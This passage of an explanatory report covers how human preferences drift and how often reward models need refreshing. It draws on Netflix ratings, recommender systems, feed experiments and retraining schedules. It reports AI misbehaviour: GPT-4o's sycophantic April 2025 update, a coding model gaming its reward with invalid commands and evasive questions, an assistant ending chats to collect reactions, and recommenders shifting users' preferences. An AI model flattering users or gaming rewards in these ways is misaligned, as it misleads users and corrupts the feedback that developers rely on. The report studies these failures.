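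So a large improvement after a refresh is not evidence that people changed their minds. Meta's results match what one would expect from such a control case: accuracy was poor on new answers and recovered after retraining, with no loss of accuracy on old examples. The simulation can't show how much of Meta's 15-point loss came from new answers, since Meta's users also sent new requests. The simulation's models were also tiny by current standards, and its gold model gave consistent labels, unlike human annotators.

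When preferences were fixed, reward models trained on all four rounds of comparisons did best. Models trained on only the latest round did worse, as did models trained on a sample of the same size drawn from all four rounds. These two groups did about equally well, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by providing more data.

New answers help even when the total amount of data stays the same. Bai and colleagues compared two assistants trained on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only answers from the earliest models and the other using an equal mixture from all three phases of collection. Workers clearly preferred the second. But dropping old answers can do harm. The third version of Llama 2's chat model learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team largely solved such problems by bringing back the best answers from all earlier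 versions.

These results support the common practice of keeping all past preference data, as long as the old judgments are still true. Wolf and colleagues' experiment deliberately excludes reversed preferences, for which Son and colleagues' simulations are a better guide.

Retraining the reward model may not be enough if the assistant has already learned bad behavior from the old one. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the assistant from its original state in every round. When they continued from the previous round's assistant, overoptimized assistants often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Repeated retraining also may not converge. A small change in the reward can change the assistant's answers a lot, as the exponential in the formula for the best policy implies. The next reward model then has to learn to score those new answers.

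Cursor's experience suggests that even feedback a few hours old can't correct a badly designed reward. Composer, its coding model, issues commands to read files or run programs. The team at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer wasn't penalised for them. Jackson and colleagues found that it had learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The team stopped both behaviours by changing the reward calculation. Rapid updates helped the team notice the problems, but more feedback under the original reward would have reinforced them.

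### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. An assistant is called sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the effect, and began restoring an earlier version the next day. It published two accounts of the episode within days, and readers can use them to roughly separate the effects of short-term feedback from those of old data.

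The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to giving too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second account says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

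Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can combine badly. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, and each of two changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.3. The honest answer still leads by 0.2 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 with both. If the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, ideal training would cut the starting model's odds of flattery to about a seventh with one change, but multiply them by 2.7 with both.

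Nie and colleagues report similar problems with users' reactions. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to reward flattery. People also tend to rate the assistant's final answer but not the useful questions it asks along the way, which teaches the model to prefer long answers over questions. The team therefore used these predictions only to help choose training examples, and never as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

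*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a related failure in a deployed assistant. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users would react with a "love" emoji, then tested three assistants on at least a million requests each. The more weight they gave this reward, the more love reactions the assistant received. The assistant with the most weight on it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. If people tend to leave reactions when they say goodbye, an assistant can get more of them by saying goodbye sooner.

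None of these failures requires old data. A thumbs-up given this morning can reward flattery, because it records how someone feels just after reading an answer. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the reward was myopic, and newer ratings of the same kind would have had the same fault. The rollback is further evidence against stale data as the main cause, because OpenAI fixed the immediate problem by going back to an older model, which had presumably learned from older data.

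Outdated tests may still have contributed. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. The standard test results looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. This was a coverage shift towards requests where flattery matters more. Tests designed mainly for requests such as recipes could easily miss the harm flattery does to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

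OpenAI has not disclosed when it collected the judgments behind the main reward, so we don't know whether it had aged in the same way. The main reward apparently still discouraged flattery when it had enough weight. OpenAI later planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. To measure that, it would have to ask people about the same advice again some weeks later, when they know how it turned out.

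## Recommender systems and assistants that change their users

When a developer asks people weeks later how some advice turned out, the advice may already have changed what they want. Recommender systems, which choose the films, posts or adverts each person sees, raised this problem before chat assistants did. Their engineers were also among the first to model drifting taste on a large scale. Each of their records had a date and a user's identity, which preference datasets usually lack.

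### Koren's model of the Netflix ratings

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million star ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. A basic model without time predicts the rating that user $u$ gives film $i$ as

$$\hat r_{ui}=\mu+b_u+b_i+q_i^\top p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is how generously the user rates films, and $b_i$ is how well people like the film. The last term is the match between the film's characteristics, $q_i$, and the user's tastes, $p_u$. Suppose the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above it, and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than most people. Without the last term, the model predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars.

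Koren let everything except $\mu$ and the film's characteristics change with time. A film's popularity gets a separate value for each period of about ten weeks. A user's generosity on day $t$ has three parts:

$$b_u(t)=b_u+\alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t)+b_{u,t}$$

The first part is constant, the second drifts gradually, and the third applies to a single day. The speed of the drift, $\alpha_u$, is specific to each user, and $\mathrm{dev}_u(t)$ grows with the time between day $t$ and the average date of that user's ratings. Each component of the user's tastes has the same three parts.

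Without the match term, a model that ignores time had a typical error of 0.980 stars on later ratings. Accounting for changes in films' popularity reduced the error to 0.977, adding gradual drift in users' generosity reduced it to 0.973, and adding single-day effects reduced it to 0.961. Single-day effects thus accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Koren suggests that they reflect a user's mood, the influence of ratings given in one sitting on each other, or another member of the household using the account. Similarly, temporary fluctuation was much larger than lasting change in the panel surveys of social attitudes.

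With the match term included, accounting for time reduced the error of Koren's best factor model from 0.891 to 0.880, a large gain by the standards of the Netflix data. A time-aware model that described each film with ten numbers did better than a basic one that used 200. According to Communications of the ACM, other researchers had noticed such patterns in the ratings but had trouble using them.

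### Why Koren kept the old ratings

Koren first tried giving old ratings less weight, at several rates of decay. Predictions improved with slower decay and were best with none. Although tastes changed, old ratings remained useful because many preferences persisted and because the ratings also contained information about the films. If many people each gave two films similar ratings within a short time, the films are probably related, even if the ratings are old.

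Discarding old ratings would also have left little to learn from. A later journal version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* reports that the average customer had rated 208 films. Customers' tastes also drift in different directions at different times, so no single time window would suit everyone. In a second model, Koren let a customer's old ratings gradually lose influence on that customer's predictions, at a rate learned for each customer, but still trained the model to reproduce every past rating with equal weight.

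Son and colleagues found that discounting older data helped most when nearly every label had reversed at once. The customers Koren studied changed separately, and much of what they had liked stayed the same. Ordinary preference data may be closer to Koren's case, but a reward model trained without annotator identities can't learn how each annotator's preferences drift. A company could keep those identities and use Koren's approach. *Memento* (2026), from advertising engineers at Meta, describes a system that retrieves relevant past examples and trains on them alongside recent ones.

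Comparisons of two answers cancel out changes in a person's generosity, $b_u(t)$, but not changes in how well people like one particular answer, $b_i(t)$.

### The jump of 2004

In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren considered three explanations. Netflix, whose recommendations led to 60% of rentals, may have started recommending films that suited people better. People may have started giving more stars for the same enjoyment, for example if Netflix had changed the meaning of five stars from "superb movie" to "loved it". Finally, the many customers who started rating in 2004 or later may have been easier to please.

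The last explanation fails, because people who had been rating films since before 2003 also began to give higher ratings. To examine the others, Koren separated the part of his model's predictions that reflects how well a film matches a user's taste from the rest. That part rose steadily from early 2004, which suggests that recommendations improved. The rest jumped once, perhaps because people began using the rating scale differently, though he couldn't identify the cause.

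The three explanations correspond to coverage shift, standard drift or a rule change, and pool change. None of them requires anyone's taste in films to have changed. An analyst who saw only the averages might easily have concluded that the public had started to like films more.

The recommender may also have contributed to the steady rise by changing its customers' tastes. The match term multiplies a film's characteristics by the customer's tastes at the time, so it rises both when people get films that suit them and when they come to like the films they get. Recalculating the term with each early customer's tastes fixed at their 2003 values would help to separate these two effects.

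### Recommenders left without retraining

Companies have since measured how recommenders perform without updates. Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, tested a system that predicts clicks on adverts at Yandex, a Russian search company. The version Yandex deployed improved predictions for search adverts by 11.7% over the existing system. Using five-day-old summaries of users' histories reduced such a gain by 0.38 points, while using a model last trained six months earlier reduced it by 3.40 points.

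In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) froze the model but kept users' histories up to date. The model's advantage over Yandex's production system, 0.81% in the main comparison, shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate it would disappear in about 16 days, but the test covered gaps of at most four days. The team now updates the model daily, training it to predict the last three days of clicks.

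Other companies report the same pattern. *TransAct* (2023) describes a ranking model that raised the number of posts people saved from Pinterest's home feed by 11%. Without retraining, the gain shrank over two weeks, but retraining twice a week kept engagement stable. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in records from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that accuracy fell quickly between updates and recovered sharply after each one.

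These losses happen much faster than any change in the attitude surveys, but much of the loss probably has causes other than changing taste. Many recommenders store a learned list of numbers for each item, so they have little information about a new advert. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019), who worked at Twitter, attribute large shifts in click rates to seasons and changes in advertising campaigns, among other factors. Meta (2025) explains the value of fresh recommendations with the example of fans discussing an event while it is happening. A reward model processes the text of an answer, so it can usually interpret a new one to some degree. The preferences it has learned may therefore stay useful for much longer than a recommender's information about the available items.

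How quickly a system goes out of date also depends on what it was trained to predict. *PinnerFormer* (2022) compares ways of summarising Pinterest users. When Pinterest updated the summaries less often, those trained to predict a user's next action lost 13.9% of their accuracy, while those trained to predict actions over the following weeks lost 8.3%. A reward model trained to predict lasting satisfaction might similarly go out of date more slowly than one trained to predict immediate reactions, though nobody has tested this on assistants.

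Newer data can also make a model worse. *Trinity* (2026), a system for recommending to new users, deploys each day's model only if it ranks items better than the current one and doesn't predict click rates noticeably worse. At Twitter, the newest records were the least complete, because people may respond to an advert long after seeing it, and until they do, the record looks like a rejection. An assistant judged on long-term satisfaction would have the same problem with its latest conversations.

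### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

People can only click on what a recommender shows them, and what they see may change what they like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting these changes before deploying a new recommender.

The method represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item as another list, $x$. The user's engagement with the item is $x^\top u_t$. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how they produce choices:

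$$P(x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;s_t(x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u_t}$$

where $s_t(x)$ is the share of the recommendations taken up by item $x$, and a higher $\beta$ means less random choices. A neural network reads a user's past recommendations and choices and estimates the user's next preferences. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, put through this rule, make the user's actual choices likely.

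The network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender makes suggestions, and the choice rule picks an item. The simulation adds that item to the user's history and repeats the process. Doing this for many users shows where their preferences would end up.

To decide whether a change is worrying, the method needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use two, which are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The second is a rough stand-in for having no recommender at all. The distance from a baseline is

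$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{base}}\big]$$

which is how much more people like what they chose than they would have with the baseline preferences. The penalized recommender maximises the sum of three scores for the same items, based on the user's current preferences and on each of the two baselines.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. In the results below, the recommenders trained directly on these users, which the paper calls oracle training. A far-sighted recommender plans for total engagement over the interaction, while a short-sighted one considers only the next choice.

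| Recommender | Score by the preferences it induced | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by shifting users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. The items users ended up choosing had no value according to their initial preferences. Adding the penalty prevented most of this change but reduced engagement by about 30%. Even the short-sighted recommender changed users' preferences somewhat, so a company can't rule out influencing users by choosing a recommender that doesn't plan ahead.

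As expected, the penalized recommender does well on the scores it was trained to raise. Its items also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), which suggests it was partly serving tastes they no longer had. This is a mild form of lock-in, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed.

Real recommenders would have to train on the network's simulations, because experimenting on people could cause the harm the method is meant to prevent. In the test, a penalized recommender trained this way did almost as well, scoring 5.48 by induced preferences and 5.61 by initial ones. But the network underestimated the harm from the worst recommender, which was far-sighted and unpenalized. It estimated that system's score by users' initial preferences at 1.28, when the actual score was −0.08. It still ranked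 that system below the penalized one.

The method makes strong assumptions about users. It needs a roughly correct rule for how they choose, although moderate errors in the rule did little damage in the test. It also needs records from varied recommenders, since a network trained on only one kind can't easily predict the effects of another. The simulated users were simple. Each user's preferences were represented by a direction on a circle and drifted towards whatever the user expected to see more of. The researchers deliberately made users more predictable in some regions, so that a far-sighted recommender would gain by moving them there. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce manipulation when recommenders gain from it, but not how often they would gain from it on real platforms.

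### Experiments on real platforms

Field experiments have mostly found smaller effects on people's views than these simulations might suggest. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly.

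In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the same period. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes and could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

That result is precise for three months, but it does not rule out slow influence. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations every three months would have been too small to detect, and if it continued at that pace, it would reach 0.6 in three years. It might equally level off or fade. Lasting change in the long-running attitude surveys was far slower than that, so an experiment could miss an effect that is large compared with normal changes in attitudes.

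Both experiments also started with people who had used the ordinary feed for years. If it had already changed them, three months without it might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found such an asymmetry in a seven-week experiment. Switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching others the opposite way had no comparable effect. One reason is that people kept following the activist accounts the algorithm had led them to.

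Short experiments can detect quick effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to increase or decrease how much hostile political content people saw on X for about ten days. This changed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The result doesn't establish how long such a change lasts.

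None of these experiments directly tests taste. Political opinions are often older and firmer than preferences about the style of a post or a chatbot's answer. Random assignment also doesn't isolate people from a platform's wider influence, because both groups have friends who use it and read news from publishers who write for it. The difference between the groups would not show an effect that the platform had on everyone.

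### The Lock-in Hypothesis

An assistant that both influences its users and learns from them could relearn its own opinions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a formal model, simulations and records of real conversations.

In the model, one AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making independent, noisy measurements. At every step the AI combines everyone's current beliefs and tells people the result, and they combine it with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of $\lambda_1$, and people give the AI's a weight of $\lambda_2$. People mistakenly treat the AI's belief as new evidence, although it already contains theirs.

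Each time confidence goes from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

the group almost certainly never converges on the true value. The recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

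Whether having millions of users makes lock-in almost inevitable depends on how the AI combines their beliefs. If it gives the whole crowd a fixed total weight $c$, so that $\lambda_1=c/(N-1)$, the condition for lock-in becomes $c\lambda_2>1$, which doesn't depend on the number of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. In the DeepMind model of assistants and norms, people are locked in when they stop learning from experience. Here they keep learning, but the recycled beliefs outweigh what they learn.

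In the simulations, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On each of four topics, initially varied opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. Because one model played every part, the convergence may also reflect the model's own biases or its tendency to agree.

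The real conversations come from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had over a year on a website offering access to ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

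If assistants reinforce what they learn from users, diversity should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data is released. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data. The results for one of them, a GPT-3.5 Turbo update from early 2024, were not significant on most of the other measures. Over the whole year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

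For the most active 1% of users, the researchers also compared each person's messages before and after the changes. Diversity fell on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two. The drop on the main measure narrowly missed significance ($p=0.07$).

The timing makes it less likely that a gradual trend explains the drops, but the assistant also changed on those dates. A new version may refuse different requests, ask different follow-up questions or be better at particular tasks, and any of these could change what people write without a feedback loop. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, and GPT-4 data are missing for about four months. With only three version changes, coincidence is also hard to rule out.

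A message shows what a user wanted help with, which may differ from what they believe. Users who have learned what an assistant does well may ask about fewer subjects without having changed any opinion. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A stronger test would randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant. AI companies could run such a test on their own users, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

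### When fresh labels confirm the influence

If an assistant changes its users, new labels can make a mistaken reward model look correct. Suppose 45% of people prefer answer A to answer B when an assistant launches, but its reward model wrongly favours A, so the assistant nearly always gives A. Over a year, a fifth of the people who preferred B get used to A and come to prefer it, which raises the share who prefer A to 56%.

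The reward model's accuracy on this pair would have been 45% at launch and 56% a year later, although the model hadn't changed. Retraining it on the new labels would give A a reward advantage of 0.24. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of A by about 11. The new reward model would describe current users accurately, and the company would have no sign that its own error had helped produce their preference.

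An assistant's influence on preferences reinforces itself only when exposure makes people like something more. Repetition can instead make them like it less. If people tire of a phrase that an assistant overuses, new preference labels may favor responses without it and so correct the reward model.

To measure how much the assistant has changed people, a company needs judgments from similar people who haven't used it. Recruiting people who avoid AI wouldn't be enough, because they probably differ from users in other ways that could explain the gap between the groups. Asking the original annotators again wouldn't help either if they have used the assistant in the meantime.

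Pinterest shows items in random order in a small share of user sessions and tests its models on data from those sessions. This removes the effect of an item's position on whether people choose it, but these users have already spent months with the ordinary recommendations, which may have influenced their tastes.

Randomly assigning people before they are exposed would work better. The company could give some new users a different assistant, say one that offers A and B equally often, and later ask both groups to judge the same pairs without knowing which assistant wrote them. If 49% of this comparison group prefer A after a year, against 56% of ordinary users, then four points of the 11-point rise would have happened anyway and seven are due to the assistant's habit of giving A. With one judgment per person, reliably detecting a seven-point difference takes about 800 people in each group,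 and a two-point difference takes nearly 10,000.

Even this group would be influenced, because its members would read text that other people had written with the usual assistant and might use a competitor's product that behaves the same way. Both kinds of exposure would shrink the measured difference, and the comparison assistant would have effects of its own. A group with no assistant would give a cleaner comparison, but its members might drop out or find one elsewhere. The company could also check against judgments collected before launch if it kept the answers, the instructions and a way to contact the same people.

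A comparison group at least lets the company know that it has to choose whose labels to use, but the difference between the groups doesn't determine which to choose. The company has to decide that itself, as it would between the eight objectives. If ordinary users prefer answers with sources because the assistant taught them to check claims, their judgment may be better than the comparison group's. If they prefer flattery because they are used to it, the comparison group is probably the better guide.

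## How often to refresh a reward model

After a company decides whose judgments to follow, it has to decide how often to collect them. Each refresh costs money and can introduce new faults, but without one the reward model falls further behind people's current preferences. How much this gap matters depends partly on how hard the company trains its assistant against the old reward.

### Harder training makes an old reward more costly

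Suppose we can describe every answer by a few independent traits, such as length and caution, and the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one on each trait. Suppose also that the reward people give an answer is a weighted sum of its traits. If we scale the reward to have a standard deviation of one too, the weights form a unit vector that points towards the answers people like.

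Training moves the assistant's average answer a distance $k$ along the arrow that the reward model learned. Meanwhile people's preferences have changed, and their arrow now differs from the old one by an angle $\varphi$. By their current preferences, the move is worth $k\cos\varphi$. The same amount of training against a fresh reward would have been worth $k$, so the old reward costs them

$$k(1-\cos\varphi)\approx\frac{k\varphi^2}{2}$$

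The approximation holds for small angles in radians, where 0.1 is about 6 degrees.

If we pick the highest-scoring of four answers from the starting model, $k$ is about 1. With 20,000 answers, it is about 4. Under ideal training with penalty weight $\beta$, $k$ equals $1/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the loss. The angle $\varphi$ determines how many rankings have changed: for two random answers from the starting model, the chance that people now rank them in the opposite order is $\varphi/\pi$.

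| Angle (radians) | Pairs that have reversed | Loss with $k=1$ | Loss with $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 32% | 0.46 | 1.84 |

At any given angle, the loss is a fixed share of what training could have gained, so harder training makes the loss larger. But in this simple setting, training on an old reward is still better than no training until the angle reaches 90 degrees, when half of all pairs have reversed.

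Real training can do worse because traits have limits. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) picture all possible policies as a solid with flat faces and a reward as a direction through it. Training on an imperfect reward first moves straight through the solid, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the true reward may then fall. Suppose an old reward favours short, confident answers, while people now want short answers with more caveats. Training helps at first by shortening the answers. Once they can't get any shorter, it can raise the old score only by removing caveats.

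In small artificial environments such as grids and branching trees, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They also prove that a developer can avoid the fall by stopping early. If the angle between the old and true rewards is at most $\theta$, training should stop when each further unit of movement raises the old reward by less than $\sin\theta$ times the maximum possible rate. A developer could use this rule to stop training earlier as a reward model ages. If the angle grew by 0.1 radians a month, for example, the threshold after five months would be 48% of the maximum rate.

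Stopping early always prevented the fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the developer assumed. Stopping early also can't teach the assistant what people now want, so it can at best postpone a refresh.

### Is this a fifth kind of Goodhart failure?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

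| Kind | What goes wrong | An example with reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score | The top-scoring answer is partly one that the reward model overrates |
| Extremal | Selection reaches regions where the score and the goal are related differently | Training produces answers unlike any that annotators judged |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal | An assistant gets more "love" reactions by ending conversations |
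| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A company's staff vote for their own model's style |

An outdated reward seems to differ from all four mechanisms. The measure may have been accurate when the company made it, but the goal has since changed. It also needs a different remedy. More labels from the original period would reduce the errors behind a regressional failure, but here they would only describe the old preferences more precisely. Manheim and Garrabrant leave room for additions, since they quote Garrabrant's earlier count of "(at least) four" mechanisms.

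However, their definition counts against treating preference change as a fifth kind of Goodhart effect, because it requires optimization to cause the collapse of the relationship between measure and goal. Preferences can change while a reward model sits unused, so optimization need not cause the collapse, although it does make the collapse more harmful. If the assistant itself changed its users' preferences, optimization is the cause and the failure is of the causal kind, as in their example of someone who builds so many windmills that the wind changes.

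Ageing differs from an extremal failure in that time passes regardless of selection, whereas in an extremal failure selection pushes the system into a new region. One could still count ageing as extremal by treating each year as a region, because one form of extremal failure is a "change in regime", where the measure relates to the goal differently in different regions.

Ageing is closest to regressional failure. At any single moment, the difference between old and new preferences acts like an error in the score, and $\cos\varphi$ is the correlation between the old score and the current one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because one can correct for it with Bayesian statistics. For an old reward, this would mean expecting only $k\cos\varphi$ from training instead of $k$. The forecast would be more accurate, but the old reward would still rank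 the same answers first. Ageing is therefore best seen as a regressional failure that gets worse with time, and a separate name is useful mainly as a reminder to check the date of the preference data.

How bad the failure gets depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that harm is more likely when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, meaning that a few errors are enormous. Most changes in taste about headings or length probably don't produce such errors. A joke that becomes cruel after a disaster might, because the old reward model would still rate it highly.

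### Working out an interval

Suppose preferences turn steadily by $v$ radians a month and each refresh brings the angle back to zero. After $t$ months the angle is $vt$ and the loss is $kv^2t^2/2$. Averaging this over an interval of $K$ months and adding the monthly cost of refreshing gives

$$\frac1K\int_0^K\frac{kv^2t^2}{2}\,dt+\frac cK=\frac{kv^2K^2}{6}+\frac cK$$

where $c$ is the cost of one refresh. The total is lowest when

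$$K^3=\frac{3c}{kv^2}$$

The refresh cost $c$ has to be in the same units as the loss. If $c$ is 0.05, one refresh is as bad as a month in which every answer is 0.05 standard deviations worse. With that cost and $v$ at 0.1, the best interval is about 1.6 months if $k$ is 4 and about 2.5 months if $k$ is 1.

| Interval (months, $k=4$) | Average loss from staleness | Monthly cost of refreshing | Total |
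|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

At the best interval, a company spends twice as much on refreshing its reward model as it loses because the model is out of date. If it loses more than it spends, it is refreshing the model too rarely.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published a measurement of $v$ for the users of a deployed assistant, or of $k$ or $c$ in these units. A developer could estimate $k$ from its own training records, but estimating $v$ requires asking comparable people to judge the same pairs at different times. The assumed drift of 0.1 radians a month is fast, since it reverses 3% of pairs every month. If preferences about answers changed more like the attitudes in the General Social Survey, so that 5% of pairs reversed in four years, the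 best interval with $k$ at 4 would be about 15 months.

The best interval also depends on how preferences move. Son and colleagues list new information, changes in who is asked, and cultural trends among the causes of drift, and these need not all turn preferences steadily. Preferences might wander at random, so that the typical angle grows with the square root of time, as $s\sqrt t$. Or they might stay still until an event turns them by an angle $J$ at once. If such events happen at a low rate of $\mu$ a month, steady turning, random wandering, and sudden shifts compare as follows.

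| How preferences change | Average loss from staleness | Best interval | Example with $k=4$, $c=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | $kv^2K^2/6$ | $K^3=3c/(kv^2)$ | 1.6 months for $v=0.1$ |
| At random | $ks^2K/4$ | $K^2=4c/(ks^2)$ | 2.2 months for $s=0.1$ |
| In sudden shifts | $k\mu(1-\cos J)K/2$ | $K^2=2c/\big(k\mu(1-\cos J)\big)$ | 2.2 months for $J=0.5$ every two years |

A wrong guess about how fast preferences change matters more under random drift than under steady drift. If preferences move ten times more slowly than a company assumed, the best interval between refreshes is ten times as long under random drift but less than five times as long under steady drift.

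The formula also assumes that a refresh takes effect at once, but a company first has to collect labels, train two models and test the result. If the new reward is already $d$ months old on release, the average loss under steady drift becomes $kv^2(K^2+3Kd+3d^2)/6$. In the main example, a delay of one month shortens the best interval from 1.6 to 1.2 months but nearly doubles the total cost. Making each refresh faster may therefore help more than refreshing more often. Training on a long window of past records has the same effect as a delay.

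Finally, the formula accounts only for changes in preferences. Wolf and colleagues showed that refreshes can help a great deal even when preferences stay the same, because the assistant's answers change. A company that refreshes its reward model with every new version of its assistant, as Meta did with its chat characters, may already do so more often than changing preferences require.

### A fixed calendar or a test

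If preferences change only occasionally, most refreshes on a fixed schedule are wasted. A company could instead test the reward model regularly and refresh it only when it fails.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives a reason not to refresh after every detected change, using the example of a model that predicts house prices. If prices have changed for studio apartments but customers ask only about mansions, retraining brings little benefit. Similarly, a company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to refresh its reward model when people's taste in poetry changes.

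*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to decide when to retrain, based on the total cost of retraining and of the model's errors. Its own method uses the record of earlier models to forecast how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be, and retrains only if retraining looks cheaper after allowing for uncertainty. The results below are for a model that predicts whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise. In the expensive case, each retraining costs as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong. In the cheap case, it costs as much as getting 10% wrong.

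| Method | Retrainings, expensive case | Total cost | Retrainings, cheap case | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Retrain when the data change | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Retrain when estimated accuracy is too low | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Forecast | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The method that reacts to changes in the data ignores cost, so it retrained equally often at both retraining costs. Forecasting did best on this dataset and on five of the six others, but when retraining was cheap, it retrained less than half as often as it should have.

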